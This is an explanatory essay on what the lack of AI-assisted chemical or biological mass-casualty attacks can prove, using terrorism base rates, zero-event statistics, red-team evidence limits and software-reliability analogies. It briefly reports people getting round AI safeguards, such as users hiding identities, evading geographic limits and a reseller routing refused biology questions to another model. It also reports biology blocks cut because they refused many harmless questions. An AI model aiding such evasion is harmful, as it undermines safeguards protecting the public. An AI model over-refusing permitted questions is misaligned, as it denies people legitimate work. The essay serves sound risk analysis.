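# What the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks can and cannot show

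## Why the gravest misuse leaves the least evidence

Post-deployment evidence is what developers and governments learn about the misuse of an AI model from its use after release, rather than from tests beforehand. It comes from providers' logs, police files, court cases, victims and the press. The public has had access to capable chatbots since late 2022, and nobody has publicly shown that one of them helped someone carry out a chemical or biological mass-casualty attack (one that kills or injures many people). This evidence comes up often in arguments about AI risk, and researchers and officials disagree about how reassuring it is.

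Much of the disagreement is about uplift, which is how much more harm a person can cause with an AI system than with other available means, such as a search engine or a textbook. A poisoner who asks a chatbot for information that any library holds gains little uplift, even if the poisoning succeeds. Uplift in biology is hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable at which experts pointed to uncertain data and to tacit knowledge, the practised laboratory skill that people rarely write down.

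### How developers learn from misuse

AI-enabled fraud is relatively easy to detect and correct. If criminals use a chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a bank, some recipients will lose money, notice within days and complain. Investigators collect the messages and pass the pattern to the developer, who finds and closes the accounts that produced them and adjusts the filters. If complaints do not fall, the developer tries something else. Each failed correction allows more fraud, but the harm is mostly recoverable and the new cases supply data for the next attempt. Developers can learn from cybercrime in a similar way, because companies find malicious software on their own machines and security firms compare samples.

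Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, published a threat report of this kind in September 2026. The report covered December 2025 through August and dealt with suspected state-sponsored groups, profit-seeking criminals and spyware vendors, among others, according to quotations in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation in the report, but such a report can include only the operations the company noticed.

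Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for tightening its safeguards on biology. It said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a skilled user with dangerous research, but it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. So it restricted a wide range of biological questions on the newer models. It based this decision on what the models might be able to do rather than on how many people had been injured, and for biological attacks there was hardly any injury count to use.

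### Where the loop breaks

The first problem is that such attacks are rare. A developer who sees no biological attack in a year cannot conclude that the safeguards worked, because history suggests roughly the same result without them.

Preparation for an attack is also easier to hide than fraud. A fraudster has to contact victims, while a person preparing a toxin has no reason to contact anyone who would complain. Failed plans can also go unrecorded. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), a summary of the terrorism data that the START consortium keeps at the University of Maryland, lists 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. Binder thinks it possible, though not demonstrated, that many successful conventional attackers had first looked into chemical or biological weapons and given up, in which case nobody would have counted those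 earlier efforts.

Research can also be dual-use, meaning that the same work or knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's September report described five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. One involved planning experiments on how a bird flu virus could adapt to mammals. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article relaying The Guardian, points out that legitimate laboratories do similar work to anticipate pandemics and develop vaccines. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could determine how, if at all, the Anthropic cases were related to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institution and its funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

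In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes Koblentz and objects that the users hid their identities and worked around the restrictions, which conscientious scientists don't do. That's a fair point, but evasion is ambiguous too, because Anthropic also reported that foreign users get around its geographic restrictions simply to reach American models. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

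Evidence from outside the AI provider can be ambiguous too. The US government built BioWatch, a network of sensors, to give early warning of a biological release in a city. Naturally occurring microbes often set it off, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that these false alarms undermined trust in the system.

Finally, correction comes after the harm, which is tolerable when the harm is one more stolen payment. But if someone used AI to build a weapon that could kill thousands, the first clear evidence might be the attack. And if the attacker used an open-weight model, the developer could not recall it, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them outside the developer's view.

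### The historical base rate

A base rate is how often an event happens in a given period, before anyone considers new evidence. Researchers estimate it by dividing the number of events by the exposure, which is the amount of time or use during which an event could have happened and been counted. Exposure is usually measured in years for terrorism, but for AI misuse it might be the months since a model's release or the number of people who have used it.

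Binder describes the most detailed public count of attacks with unconventional weapons. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events by non-state actors with an ideological motive from 1990 to 2024. Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and most of the rest were plots that went no further. About 84 percent of the attacks involved a chemical agent. Only 28 involved a biological agent, less than one a year. Every biological attack or attempt on record since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison made by a living organism, rather than a living pathogen.

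Biological agents figure in 22 percent of all the events but in 10 percent of the attacks. Roughly one in five events with a biological agent reached the point of an attempt, compared with about half of those with a chemical agent. One reason, according to Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is that living organisms change and respond to their surroundings, so making a weapon of them takes long trial and error. They argue that the skill this requires is a higher barrier than obtaining the material.

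How many attacks killed more than ten people, or more than a hundred? Binder gives no such tally. His totals do set a ceiling, though. He knows of 546 deaths from the agents themselves over the whole period, so at most five attacks can have caused more than a hundred known deaths each, and at most 49 can have caused more than ten. The true figures are probably much lower, since those ceilings assume that almost all the deaths fell in such attacks. On the other side, the number of deaths in 28 of the attacks is unknown. Only 65 attacks, about 23 percent, are known to have killed anyone through the agent. (Binder prints 31.3 percent, which does not fit his own totals.)

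Of the two best-known cases, the lower threshold of ten deaths includes the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway but leaves out the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which shaped American policy for years. Peter Bergen, in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), puts the deaths at 13 in Tokyo and five from the letters. *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece on AI and terrorism, gives 19 for Tokyo. A threshold based on injuries would give a different picture. Binder counts at least 5,845 people injured, an average of about 37 for each of the 159 attacks that appear to have injured anyone.

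The attacks, which averaged about eight a year over the long run, were also unevenly spread over time. Aum Shinrikyo accounts for a surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for another in 2007, and Islamic State for a third from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any type, including plots, so the quiet period was already under way when chatbots arrived.

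Databases differ in what their compilers let in, and this changes the answer more than one might expect.

| Collection | Period | What it includes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current START event database (Binder) | 1990–2024 | Ideological CBRN attacks, attempts and plots | 593 events, of which 284 attacks or attempts |
| START criminal event database (Binder) | Mainly 2014–2023 | CBRN events with a purely criminal motive | 71 events, of which 48 attacks or attempts |
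| POICN (START) | 1990–2016 | Ideological CBRN attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" | 517 events |
| General terrorism count (Ouvry) | 49 years | Terrorist events of every kind, sorted by weapon | 344 chemical and 36 biological among 201,183 |

START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* includes plans that never reached a target, so dividing its 517 events by the years it covers would not give a rate of attacks. START's Global Terrorism Database records terrorist attacks of every kind but leaves out plots that never got under way. In a similar general count by Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, about 0.2 percent of attacks were chemical or biological. Older collections had a worse problem because their compilers, according to START, made little effort to check whether events had happened at all.

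Terrorism data miss people who kill for criminal rather than ideological motives. Binder found 12 individuals who had each killed five or more people with such agents, 203 in total, and all had criminal motives. Only one was known to have an advanced education, and lone individuals without much training are the group that worries those who expect AI to provide uplift. The small criminal database adds 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries, most of them within a decade.

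Death tolls from chemical weapons also depend on which deaths are counted. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the chlorine bombers in Iraq, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people, not the chlorine. A researcher who adds up everyone killed in those attacks will get a larger number than Binder, who counts only deaths from the agent.

### The record as of December 2026

As of December 2026, no public report links a chemical or biological mass-casualty attack to help from an AI system, whether the threshold is ten deaths or a hundred. Nobody keeps an official register of such cases, so this statement rests on the lack of a counter-example in news reports, court documents and research. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, makes the closest published claim. It finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started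 a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. That finding is narrower because it does not cover the more likely case of a person using AI as an assistant.

The statement is limited to "mass-casualty" attacks to exclude cases with one intended victim, like the one in Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026), in which a man suing OpenAI in California alleges that his wife planned to poison him with ChatGPT's help.

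The word "attack" is there because of a case in India. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men over an alleged plan, linked to Islamic State, to poison people in public places with ricin, a toxin from castor seeds. Investigators stopped it before any attack, and no court has yet tested the charges, as IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* stresses. The suspects reportedly used chatbots and AI search tools to research the toxin, but Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

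Some violent attacks have involved chatbots. Breaking Defense reports that law enforcement described the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, according to its *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that they had used AI to plan attacks. Juelich describes that use as still conventional in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Some of the former members said, however, that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

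### Four statements that people run together

"There has been no AI-enabled attack" can mean that no such attack occurred, that nobody recognised one, that nobody traced one to AI, or that nobody made one public. If no attack occurred, the other three statements follow, but each of them could also be true if an attack did occur. Outsiders directly observe only the lack of a public case.

A chemical attack on a crowd is relatively easy to recognise, because many people fall ill in one place at one time. A biological attack is harder to recognise, because its victims may fall ill days later and far apart, and doctors may mistake it for a natural outbreak.

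Detecting an attack and tracing it are separate tasks. In 2001 investigators quickly knew that someone was sending anthrax by post. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", which pointed towards jihadists, yet the FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist had acted alone. According to an item listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still considers the United States not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack. To trace an attack to AI, investigators must find the culprit and then the chat records.

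Public accounts of a plot can leave out AI's role, as the Indian case shows. The investigating agency's statement on the charges, as reported in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, does not mention AI. A researcher who coded the case from that article alone would record it as a plot without AI. Details also often become public years after an event, so Binder's team searched back to January 2000 for events it had missed. The team suspects that the United States accounts for so many of the individual plotters in its data mainly because American courts are relatively open.

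Detection sensitivity is the probability that someone recognises a real case of misuse. For an AI-assisted attack, it is roughly the chance that authorities recognise the event as an attack multiplied by the chance that they then trace it to AI. If those chances were 90 and 50 percent, to use invented values, sensitivity would be 45 percent. If officials then published four in five of the cases they traced, the public would hear of 36 percent of attacks. No one has measured these values for biological attacks, and there are probably too few cases on record to do so.

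## What can be inferred statistically from zero attacks

A count of zero still puts an upper limit on how often attacks happen. Calculating that limit requires the exposure and an assumption about how attacks arise. The calculation works for any definition of a mass-casualty attack, as long as the count and the rate use the same one. After three or four years without an attack, the limit is high.

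### The rule of three

Suppose that attacks occur at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, and that one attack makes the next neither more nor less likely. This is the Poisson model. Under it, the probability of seeing no attack in T years is exp(−λT), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The higher the rate, the less probable a long quiet stretch becomes. The upper limit is the rate at which the quiet stretch would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

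exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and λ is about 3/T.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 JAMA article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For a series of n patients, the upper limit on the risk per patient is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

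Three years without an attack are therefore consistent with a rate of up to one attack a year, and the four years since late 2022 with up to three every four years. Both limits are looser than the one the historical record already gave. Binder's totals allow at most five attacks with more than a hundred known deaths in 35 years, or one every seven years. If AI had multiplied that rate by seven, it would be one attack a year, which three years without an attack would not rule out.

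The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate were one attack a year or higher, three years without an attack would occur at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below one a year.

The limit also depends on detection sensitivity, d, the fraction of attacks that are recognised. Recognised attacks occur at a rate of dλ, so the limit rises to 3/(dT). If d = 0.5, the limit after three years without a recognised attack is two attacks a year. This assumes that attacks are missed at random. If doctors mistook every attack of a certain kind for a natural outbreak, d would be zero for that kind, and the absence of recognised attacks would set no limit on its rate. The count also excludes attacks still in preparation.

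Measuring exposure in users rather than years gives the same limit on attacks per year. Suppose 500 million people used chatbots for three years and none of them carried out an attack. The limit per person is then tiny, at three in 500 million, but across all 500 million people it amounts to three attacks in three years, or one a year.

Splitting the record by type of weapon raises the overall upper limit. An analyst who calculates separate limits for chemicals, toxins and living pathogens, then adds them, gets an upper limit of three attacks a year from the same three years without an attack. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this, because combining several limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 5 percent level set for each.

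The result also depends on when the count starts. Someone who starts counting the day after the last attack will always find a period without attacks. Counting from the arrival of capable chatbots avoids this problem because attacks did not determine that date. Checking the data repeatedly and stopping when they look good causes a similar problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a limit for AI testing that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

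### How much the prior matters

Nobody comes to this question knowing only the last three years. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. A convenient prior for Poisson events is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ).

Its mean is a/b, and it roughly describes the beliefs of someone who has already watched for b years and counted a attacks. The probability of a further T years without a recognised attack is exp(−dλT). Multiplying the two gives

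λ^(a−1) × exp(−(b + dT)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with mean a/(b + dT). The quiet years simply join the years already watched, after a discount for imperfect detection.

The table gives the results for three quiet years with perfect detection. All rates are attacks per year.

| Prior | a | b | Mean before | Mean after | 95% upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every rate equally plausible | 1 | 0 | none | 0.33 | 1.00 |
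| Jeffreys, another "neutral" choice | 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| One attack in 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One attack in 7 years | 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Five attacks in 35 years | 5 | 35 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| One attack in 100 years | 1 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0097 | 0.029 |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three. After three years with no recognised attack, someone who expected one a year should cut their estimate to 0.25 a year, while someone who expected one a century should hardly change theirs. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 26. If authorities recognise only half of attacks, the first person should cut their estimate only to 0.4 a year. The priors of one attack in seven years and five in 35 have the same mean, but the second represents more experience, so the same three years change it less.

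The posterior also gives the probability of t further years without an attack, which is ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a if detection is perfect. After three years without an attack, the probability of three more is 50 percent under the flat prior and 68 percent under the prior of five attacks in 35 years.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists switch to a new contrast agent, and none of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, so the limit allows the new one to be twelve times as dangerous. (The old agent itself would have produced no reactions in 167 patients about 78 percent of the time.)

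Winkler and his co-authors then tried a family of supposedly neutral priors on the same data. The upper limits ranged from 1.8 percent to arbitrarily close to zero. They objected to these priors because each one gave a 50 percent chance that more than half of all patients would react, which no radiologist would believe. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95 percent chance that the new risk was below 0.75 percent, gave an upper limit of 0.11 percent when combined with the data from the 167 patients. They concluded that analysts should use what they know and be open about it.

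They also warned that a deliberately cautious estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A cautious analyst might use the rule of three to set a high false-alarm rate for the test, which would put the baby's chance of having the disorder below 2 percent. With a prior based on expert advice, the chance was about 5 percent. A health department could likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm signals a real biological attack if it deliberately chose a high estimate of the false-alarm rate.

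### Telling two low rates apart

Many disputes about catastrophic attacks concern rates far below one a year. Take annual rates of 0.15 and 1.0 percent, which come from expert forecasts. One is nearly seven times the other, and a government would care a great deal which was right. The likelihood ratio compares how probable three quiet years are under each:

exp(−3 × 0.0100) / exp(−3 × 0.0015) = exp(−3 × 0.0085) = 0.975.

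A ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the higher one from 50 percent to 49.4 percent. Bringing the ratio down to 1 to 20 would take ln 20 / 0.0085, or about 350, years without a recorded attack, and about 700 years if authorities recognised only half of attacks.

One attack in three years would be much stronger evidence than none. It is 6.5 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 87 percent. It would then take about 220 more years without an attack to bring that probability back to 50 percent.

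Years without an attack are evidence against high attack rates. Three such years give a likelihood ratio of exp(−3 × 0.9), or about 1 to 15, for a rate of one attack a year compared with one a decade. If only half of attacks would be detected, the ratio is about 1 to 4. The record therefore counts against a prediction of yearly AI-enabled attacks from the start, but it is almost no evidence against a 1 percent annual risk.

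### Kaur's ceiling on what a test can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests of AI models. In red teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model, sometimes using a benchmark, which is a fixed list of prompts. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, within a given budget. A test has one ceiling for reassuring results and another for alarming ones. For a benchmark, the most reassuring result is no harmful output.

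Kaur's main example compares a risky model, which gives harmful output on a fraction p of prompts, with a safer one that does so half as often. After n clean prompts, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, or roughly exp(−np/2) when p is small.

This is the calculation for quiet years again, with prompts instead of years. The tester chooses a standard, τ, that the ratio has to reach. At τ = 0.5, for instance, a clean sheet must at least halve the odds that the model is the risky one. If N is the largest number of prompts anyone could afford to run, the boundary lies at about

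p = 2 ln(1/τ)/N.

Kaur's first theorem states that above a certain harm rate, some affordable benchmark can meet the standard by finding no harmful outputs. The second states that below that rate, no affordable benchmark can meet it, however varied the prompts are. For 100,000 prompts and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 harmful outputs per 100,000 prompts. The true rates of chemical and biological misuse are disputed and mostly unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that they fall below the boundary. If they do, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such misuse and rely on other kinds of evidence.

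The choice of τ depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs τ = 0.01. If the risky model fails on one prompt in 100, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure. If it fails on one in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097. The same standard requires about 540 years without an attack to distinguish an annual attack rate of 0.15 percent from one of 1.0 percent.

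Kaur also compares finding no harmful outputs with finding one, using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. The table gives the weight of each result in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Finding no harmful outputs always favours the safer model.

| Harm rate of the risky model | Clean sheet | One harmful output | Which model one harmful output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
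| 1 in 100 | 3.779 | 2.772 | Safer |
| 1 in 200 | 1.882 | 0.879 | Safer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Risky |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.963 | Risky |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | Risky |

The two results provide the same amount of evidence at what Kaur calls the crossing rate, which in this example is about ln 2 / n, or one harmful output in 750 prompts. Above that rate, finding no failures provides more evidence than finding a single failure, and below it the reverse is true. A benchmark with more prompts has a lower crossing rate.

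Kaur presents the clean sheet's advantage as a corrective to people who dismiss benchmarks, but readers can easily make too much of it. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the risky model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also favours the safer model. The same is true at any rate above about 1 in 375, so the single failure is also reassuring in both rows where the clean sheet is stronger evidence. The clean sheet outweighs a failure that points to danger only at rates between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

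When failures are rare, a test with no failures is close to worthless as evidence. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts about 59 percent of the time, and one that fails on one in 10,000 would pass them all 95 percent of the time. After 520 prompts without a failure, a developer can report only an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 174.

Better testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose a skilled team would succeed against 90 percent of risky models and 10 percent of safe ones. If that team tries and fails, the failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. To estimate the 90 percent, testers need to try their methods on a model that they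 know has the dangerous ability. Surveillance for real attacks can't be checked this way, because nobody can stage secret attacks to measure how many the authorities detect.

### When attackers choose their moment

The theorems assume independent trials and a fixed harm rate. Independence is doubtful even within a benchmark, because many prompts come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size is about 29 percent of the number of prompts. The 520 prompts would then count as roughly 150 independent ones.

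Attacks also come in clusters, like the surges in Binder's data. Suppose attacks average one a year but come in short campaigns of five, with one campaign every five years on average. The chance of three years without an attack is then 55 percent, compared with 5 percent if attacks were independent. If attacks come in campaigns of five, three years without one limit the rate to one campaign a year, or five attacks a year.

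A group might also delay an attack to wait for a more useful model, a war or an election. The years it spends waiting look the same as years in which nobody wanted to attack, and they don't count as tests that the safeguards passed. The attack rate can also change for other reasons, such as better models. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers who studied a similar problem in software, noted that a changing failure rate requires more testing than a constant one, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

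Attackers also choose their requests. Someone who finds a weakness in the safeguards can exploit it repeatedly, even if a random sample of prompts would almost never hit it. Kaur argues more generally that harmful inputs could be very rare in testing but very common in deployment, so finding no harm in testing sets no upper limit on harm in deployment without a further assumption linking the two. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' messages.

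Li and colleagues try to estimate the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen in testing, much as a biologist might estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. Their basic method draws test inputs independently from a fixed distribution that matches real use. An extension lets the test inputs come from a different distribution, if the developer knows how it differs. This could work well for coding mistakes, but nobody knows the distribution of attackers' requests, and it may change once attackers learn which requests get through.

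Evidence from real use has an advantage over a benchmark because it includes whatever real attackers there are. But its effective sample is much smaller, and often no one knows which users were attackers.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, when some critical equipment in civil aircraft had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

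Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take over 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Researchers counting attacks cannot shorten the wait by adding copies, because they have only one world to observe.

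The paper also examines a process much like the way AI developers learn from misuse. Programmers run the software until it fails, fix the fault and repeat, then use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to below 0.1 percent as programmers removed the first six bugs. The trend suggested that 23 fixes would be enough to meet the target. But each remaining bug was harder to trigger, and finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. An AI developer who closes fraudsters' accounts is at the early stage of this process, when failures are common and the developer can learn from each one.

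Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Testing time can become manageable if a system handles few inputs and testers can run through them much faster than in normal operation. Red teaming uses a similar shortcut, since testers can make thousands of attempts quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that computers had made simulated software testing much cheaper, but people then had to ask whether the test environment and the method of spotting failures were trustworthy. For misuse tests, the equivalent doubt is whether the testers behave like real attackers.

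The 2011 article revisited *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The 1993 paper reviewed the available arguments for reliability, including testing, good engineering practice and backup systems, and found that each ran into limits as the target failure rate got lower. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often still fell short of the target by several orders of magnitude. The paper concluded that nobody yet had a way to confirm such low failure rates in systems that rely on complex software, whether from failure-free testing or from all the evidence together.

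Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit on reliability claims depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Some readers thought they had set a fixed numerical limit, which they denied. They also rejected the argument that it was right to certify aircraft software without proof of such low failure rates because nobody could provide it. Their alternatives were to leave a system out of service, to use it while admitting that confidence in it is limited, or to set a less demanding target, which they saw as a political decision about acceptable risk.

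### Worst-case priors

The answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people can defend a complete one. Software researchers have developed a partial solution called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that he or she can justify, then uses the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites applications to the safety of autonomous vehicles.

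A small example shows how it works. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident, on other grounds, that the annual attack rate is at most 0.15 percent, and has no view on how the remaining 10 percent is spread. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is no higher than 1 percent. The most damaging prior puts the 90 percent exactly at 0.15 percent, and the other 10 percent just above 1 percent. Still higher rates would make the quiet record less probable, and so would be easier to rule out. After three quiet years, the worst-case odds in favour of the claim are

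(0.9/0.1) × exp(3 × 0.0085) = 9.23.

Three years without an attack raise confidence in the claim from 90 percent to 90.2 percent. For the weaker claim that there is no more than one attack a year, the same three years raise confidence from 90 percent to 99.4 percent. This calculation assumes that every attack is detected, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the prior beyond the 90 percent belief.

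This method partly avoids the kind of caution that Winkler and colleagues warned against, because it looks for the worst value of the final answer instead of adding pessimism to each input. For example, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. But the assessor still has to choose the right quantity to be cautious about, as in the example of the newborn's test result.

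*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, an approach that would suit attacks better than the simple Poisson model. No version of the method can supply the initial 90 percent belief, though. In the example, almost all of the final confidence in the 1 percent claim came from that belief, so the assessor would need to justify it with something other than the absence of attacks.

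### Rare attacks can dominate the expected harm

The calculations so far count all attacks above a threshold equally. The expected number of deaths a year is the attack rate multiplied by the average number of deaths per attack, and a record of zero attacks puts no limit on that average.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard examined whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event in their data. Clauset and Woodard fitted several statistical models to a worldwide database of attacks with all kinds of weapons, and estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance that at least one event that large would have occurred since 1968. This suggests that such an attack was unlikely but broadly consistent with the pattern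 of smaller attacks.

Terrorism deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that very large attacks are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. One model that Clauset and Woodard used is the power law. Suppose that, among attacks that kill at least ten people, the chance of killing at least x is (x/10)^−1.4, which is close to their fit. Only about one in 630 of these attacks would kill a thousand people or more, but those few would account for 16 percent of expected deaths. If the exponent were −1.1, about one in 160 would be that large, and they would account for 63 percent. Even with that exponent, a record of 100 attacks would contain none of them about half the time, and an average calculated from a record without one would miss most of the expected harm.

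The chemical and biological record is at least as vulnerable to this problem. Binder's 284 attacks killed a known total of 546 people, or about two each. One attack that killed 5,000 would raise the average to about 19. The data can't show how likely such an attack is, because a fitted curve gives little information about attacks far larger than any on record. Even for an event that had already happened, the models that Clauset and Woodard fitted gave estimates that differed by a factor of three. There may also be a practical limit on the size of an attack, such as how much of an agent a small group can produce.

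### Catastrophes that leave no observers

In their 2010 paper "Anthropic Shadow", Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that there is another reason historical records understate the risk of the very worst events. If a catastrophe had wiped out humanity, nobody would be around to record it. Suppose 100 planets have intelligent life, and half of them suffer a disaster that only one in ten survives. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, only five of which have the disaster in their history. Their inhabitants would see a rate of about 9 percent, when the true rate was 50 percent.

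*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) disputes the conclusion. The disagreement is partly about whether survival counts as evidence. If people take their own existence as given, a past without extinction is no evidence about the risk, because they could not have seen any other past. If they treat their survival as something they have learned, it is evidence that the risk is low, because a lower risk makes survival more probable.

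For AI-enabled attacks, the argument matters only at or near the scale of human extinction, because an attack that killed a million people would leave billions who could notice it.

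## Why a quiet record for old models says little about new ones

The rule of three assumes that the attack rate stays the same throughout the period counted. If the rate changes over time, the process is non-stationary, and its past rate may not hold now. The chatbots of late 2022 and late 2026 are very different products, so an analyst who adds up all the months since 2022 is treating several short records as one long one.

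### What changes between generations

The most obvious change is that newer models are more capable, which raises the risk. In a 2023 experiment, people who planned a hypothetical biological attack with a language model showed no statistically significant improvement over people who had only the internet. Two years later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described a similar trial with Claude 4 models whose safeguards the company had removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans of people who had used Claude, and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. Both trials tested only written plans, and building a weapon takes much more than a plan. But the reassuring 2023 result applied to the models of that time, and it no longer held for the models tested two years later.

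Models have also become more autonomous. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. This raises the risk, because users can hand over work they would once have had to understand and do themselves.

More users mean more expected attacks, even if the average user is no more dangerous than before. Attackers also get better at using the tools as they learn which requests get through and which models are more permissive. Anthropic's threat report describes a reseller that sent refused biology questions to a competitor's model.

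Safeguards can change considerably within the life of a single model, and those changes can raise or lower the risk. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut those blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless questions. Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology.

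A newer model isn't always a stronger one, either. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 less capable than its larger models and thought it gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. From here on, "generation" means a step up in the strongest models that people can use.

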